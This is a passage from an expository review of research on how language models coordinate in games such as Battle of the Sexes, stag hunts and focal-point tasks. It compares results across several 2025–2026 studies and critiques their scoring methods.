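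Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied this problem in a simpler game, where two players earn 5 points each if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. They built players from Llama 3.3 70B that reasoned about each other to different depths. A level-0 player doesn't model its partner. A level-1 player assumes its partner is at level 0 and responds to the move it expects. A level-2 player assumes its partner is at level 1.

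The researchers started each 15-round game from a failed round and showed each player only their partner's previous move. Pairs whose reasoning levels differed by one earned the full 75 points each, and all other pairs earned 0. Two level-1 players each expected the other to switch after a failure, so neither switched and they failed again. Two level-2 players also scored 0, so deeper reasoning didn't help by itself.

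Two copies of GPT-4 with SCoT matched in every round, although by this logic they should be at risk of mismatching, since both predict their partner in the same way. They probably avoided this because both opened with Football, perhaps due to option bias, and so never had to recover from a mismatch. If each had opened with the other's favourite, they might have had much more trouble.

Mu and colleagues also built a player that works out its partner's level. It tracks what a level-0, level-1 and level-2 partner would have done in each round, and relies on the level that has best predicted its partner's moves. With partners at a fixed level, it earned at least 70 of the 75 points. But two copies of it scored 0, because they adjusted in the same way at the same time. When each copy instead chose among the three predictions at random, favouring those with a better record, the two averaged 68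 points. The randomness made the copies behave differently, which Andalman and Kemp had identified as a condition for identical players to start alternating.

The match in levels mattered less when the researchers added a third option and made the model's answers more random. Well-matched pairs then averaged between 47 and 74 points, and other pairs between 35 and 66. Both players in these games always earned the same amount, so neither had a reason to care who switched. In Battle of the Sexes, the players prefer different outcomes, so a player who predicts its partner perfectly still has to decide whether to give way.

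## How do newer models choose between equilibria?

GPT-4's failure to take turns remains a standard example of how language models play coordination games, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites it. Some later models match their partners much more often. But most newer experiments record only whether the players matched, so it is often unclear whether the players took turns or one always gave way.

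### Ten rounds between newer models

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested four models in February 2025 with their software of the same name, which runs games between language models. Each game had ten rounds and used the payoffs of 10 and 7. Both agents ran on the same model, and the prompt gave each a cooperative or selfish personality. The researchers ran the games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, and repeated each setup ten times.

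In the first round, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B tended to choose a different option from the copy of themselves they were playing with, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched its copy more often. All four improved as the game went on. By the last round, Claude coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Mistral Large still had moderate trouble matching and Llama remained largely uncoordinated. The article's text names GPT-4o but its table of models lists GPT-4, so it is unclear which one the researchers tested.

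Scores fell sharply when agents had a selfish personality, as one would expect if both insisted on their own favourite. All four models coordinated better in French than in the other languages. Every agent had an assigned personality, so these results don't show how the models play without one. They also don't show whether Claude's agents took turns.

### When the agents can talk

Communication might help, since two players who agree on an option no longer have to guess. In July 2025, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*. In each round, each agent sent one message, which both could read, before choosing.

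The messages did not help the models coordinate. GPT-4o went from almost complete mismatching in the first round to moderate coordination in the last without messages, but it improved only slightly with them and coordinated less well overall. Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly over the ten rounds without messages and got slightly worse with them. Llama earned at least as much with messages in Vietnamese, but often did slightly better without them in English and Arabic. The confidence intervals were wide, partly because the researchers ran only a third as many games of Battle of the Sexes as of the prisoner's dilemma.

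Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the messages may have introduced noise or misalignment, but say the causes need further study. They analyzed the length and vocabulary of the messages, not what the agents proposed. Perhaps both agents argued for their own favourite outcome, or both offered to give way, and they couldn't resolve the conflict because each sent only one message. Llama 4 Maverick could make some use of messages, since they made it more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma in Arabic and in most of the English games.

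### A pooled score for 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models, ranging from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, across 38 games. Two of the games were versions of Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7, and one version swapped the players' favourites. Affonso randomised the labels and order of the options. The models could write out their reasoning, which GPT-4 could not do in Akata and colleagues' main experiments.

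All 25 models had coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85. Their cooperation rates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged much more widely, from 1.5% to 71.5%. Affonso concludes that models from different developers are similarly competent at coordination.

This is weak evidence about Battle of the Sexes, because the rate pools six games, and four of them are different games: two stag hunts, a focal-point game and matching pennies. In matching pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so in equilibrium both choose at random and match half the time. If the six games count equally, a model that plays this equilibrium and matches in every round of the other five games scores only about 0.92.

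Suppose a model matches in every round of the stag hunts and the focal-point game, and in half the rounds of matching pennies. By the same arithmetic, it would get the lowest pooled rate, 0.62, if it matched in only 11% of Battle of the Sexes rounds, and the highest, 0.85, if it matched in 80%. So the best models probably coordinated well in Battle of the Sexes, but the weakest may have hardly coordinated at all, despite its pooled rate of 0.62.

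Affonso reports no separate rate for Battle of the Sexes and no measure of alternation, although one of the fixed-strategy programs the models played against did alternate. The nine models in the frontier group, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against these programs, once each per game. The other 16 models played one another and themselves, five times per pairing.

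### One choice, with no history or messages

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play a single round without communicating, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes as they could in repeated play. The researchers told each copy that its partner was the same model, showed it the payoff table and asked it to maximise its own reward. Each copy then gave a probability for each option, and the researchers calculated the pair's expected joint payoff.

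The study tested 13 models. Eleven were open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The other two, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026), appear to be the newest models with published results for Battle of the Sexes.

The scores run from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means the best possible joint payoff and −1 the worst. A score of 0 is the joint payoff in the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, which in Battle of the Sexes is the mixed equilibrium. In the researchers' example, a match pays 3 points to the player who gets their favourite and 2 to the other, and a mismatch pays nothing. In the mixed equilibrium each player insists with probability 3/5, so they match with probability 2 × 3/5 × 2/5, or 48%, and earn 2.4 points between them. If a pair matches with probability *m*, its expected joint payoff is 5*m* and its score is

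- (5*m* − 2.4) / (5 − 2.4) if it matches at least 48% of the time
- (5*m* − 2.4) / 2.4 if it matches less often.

| Score | Expected joint payoff | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 3.96 | 79% |
| 0.47 | 3.62 | 72% |
| 0 | 2.4 | 48% |
| −0.88 | 0.29 | 6% |
| −1 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in Battle of the Sexes, so its copies matched roughly three times in four. It did about as well in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in the other four types of game. At the other extreme, Gemma 4 e4B, a small open model from Google, scored −0.88 in Battle of the Sexes, so its copies almost never matched. These matching rates are approximate, because the researchers averaged each score over versions of the game with two to five options.

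Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. With three options, its average score over all the games was 0.99. The maximum score in any game is 1, so if the seven types count equally, the model must have scored about 0.9 or higher in the three-option Battle of the Sexes. Its overall average was lower with two options (0.89) and four (0.77), so it could have scored lower in those versions of Battle of the Sexes.

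### Why identical copies fail to match

Two copies of a model reason in similar ways, which helps when they need to make the same choice. If each picks Football with probability *p* in a pure coordination game with two options, they match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This probability is at least one half and approaches 1 as the model becomes more consistent.

In Battle of the Sexes, the copies have opposite favourites. If each picks its own favourite with probability *p*, they match only when one picks its own favourite and the other doesn't, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is never more than one half, and it approaches zero as the model becomes more consistent. Gemma 4 e4B's score is about what a pair would get if each copy picked its own favourite 97% of the time, or if each picked the other's favourite 97% of the time.

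So a pair can match more than half the time only if its copies follow a rule that treats the two players differently. "Follow player 1's favourite" would work, and "pick the first option" would work if both copies see the options in the same order. GPT-5.6 Luna's copies must have relied on something like this at least some of the time. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the option labels so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't look like coordination, but two copies with that habit would still match in any trial where they saw the same order.

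Games in which the players have to choose *different* options were the hardest in the benchmark. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B, scored below −0.5 in these games, although all three had positive scores in the pure coordination game. Larger open models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

### Matching and differing without a conflict of interest

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues compared the two kinds of task directly in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), using games in which the players have no conflict of interest. In November 2025 they gave 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour. In the first version, players only had to give a valid answer. In the second, they were rewarded for giving the same answer as a partner, and in the third, for giving a different one. The researchers gave each model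 every version of each request 50 times and calculated how often two independent answers agreed.

| Task | People | Copies of the same model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models were much better than people at matching a partner's answer and much worse at giving a different one. Some of their success at matching came from giving similar answers even when they didn't have to match, but they also shifted toward focal points when they did. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when they were asked only for a positive number, and 78.8% when they had to match a partner.

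Individual models varied widely around these averages. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed about 92% of the time in all three versions, so the reward had almost no effect on them. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro adapted much more, with copies agreeing in 75% and 85% of cases when they had to match, but in only 11% and 12% when they had to differ. Overall, reasoning models were better than other models at differing and about as good at matching.

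The models had trouble differing even though they could come up with many possible answers. When the researchers asked them to list 100 answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. The models also usually understood the task, since their written reasoning discussed choosing something obscure. But two copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way can arrive at the same one. Raising the temperature lowered agreement in all three versions, but not by a statistically significant amount. Lowering it made copies agree significantly more often, which helped them match but made it harder to differ.

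Randomness is less useful in a single round of Battle of the Sexes, where players need to match, than in games where they need to differ. Two players who each pick at random from 100 answers will differ 99% of the time, but if they each flip a coin between Football and Ballet, they will match only half the time. In a repeated game, randomness can still help players start taking turns.

Ballestero and colleagues found that telling a model its partner was a copy had little effect on average, even though the model could then predict the partner by examining its own reasoning. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when the models had to match and fell by 2.0 points when they had to differ, and neither change was statistically significant. However, models without built-in reasoning got significantly better at differing. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents coordinated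 less well after learning that the same model was playing both roles. When a game in that study offered two possible focal points, one based on the meaning of the options and the other on the structure of the task, agents did not choose consistently between them.

### Focal points that depend on what the partner knows

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether models can find a focal point when it depends on what each player knows. They gave each player a profession and showed both players the same four words in random order. One word fitted the first player's profession, another fitted the second's, a third was loosely related to both, and the fourth was a common word unrelated to either. The players had to choose the same word without communicating.

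The researchers varied what the players knew about each other, and told both players who knew what:

- **Both know the other's profession.** The natural choice is the word related to both professions.
- **Only player 1 knows the other's profession.** Player 2 can recognise only the word for their own profession, so player 1 should choose that word too.
- **Neither knows the other's profession.** The unrelated word is the only one that doesn't depend on private information.

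Fourteen models each played 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other models, which included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models with up to 31 billion parameters, failed to meet at the expected word in more than half of the games even when both players knew everything. When only player 1 knew the other's profession, they met at the expected word in about 20 to 30% of games. That rate is low, but higher than the 6% expected if both players picked at random.

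The second condition is like Battle of the Sexes in that one player has to give up their own word. Here the difference in what the players know determines who should give way. Most failures came from player 1, who chose their own word or the shared one without accounting for what player 2 didn't know.

When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed unless they were prompted to consider the other player's identity and knowledge. With that prompt, which resembles SCoT, most succeeded in 10 to 30% of games. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without it. Weaker models often reasoned about their partner but got the facts wrong, for example by assuming that the partner knew something only the model had been told.

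### Taking a risk together in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, the players agree on the best outcome and only have to trust each other enough to reach it. In Sinishaw and colleagues' one-shot games, the small models Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B did well in the stag hunt and the public goods game, scoring between 0.7 and 0.9. When two copies of a model play the stag hunt, identical reasoning helps because both can choose the stag and neither has to give way.

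*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on a stag hunt played by groups of two to five copies. Agents who chose the stag earned 4 points each if enough of the group did so, and 0 otherwise. Those who chose the hare always earned 2. In a two-player game where both must choose the stag to succeed, an agent should therefore choose it if its partner is more than 50% likely to do the same. Without any interference, average payoffs came close to the maximum of 4.

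The agents had more help than in most of the other experiments. They chose one after another, could see the earlier choices, and were asked in the prompt to help the group reach the best equilibrium.

The researchers also had a program reverse some agents' choices before the others saw them. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the success rate was 97% when the program reversed one agent's choices and 12% when it reversed four agents' choices. Most of that drop came directly from the reversals, because the agents' original choices would still have been enough for success in 78% of rounds. But the agents also responded to what they saw. Those whose own choices were not reversed chose the stag less often as the program reversed the choices of more of their partners. The researchers estimated that an agent that had seen only stag choices was about 50 percentage points more likely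 to choose the stag than one that had seen only hare choices.
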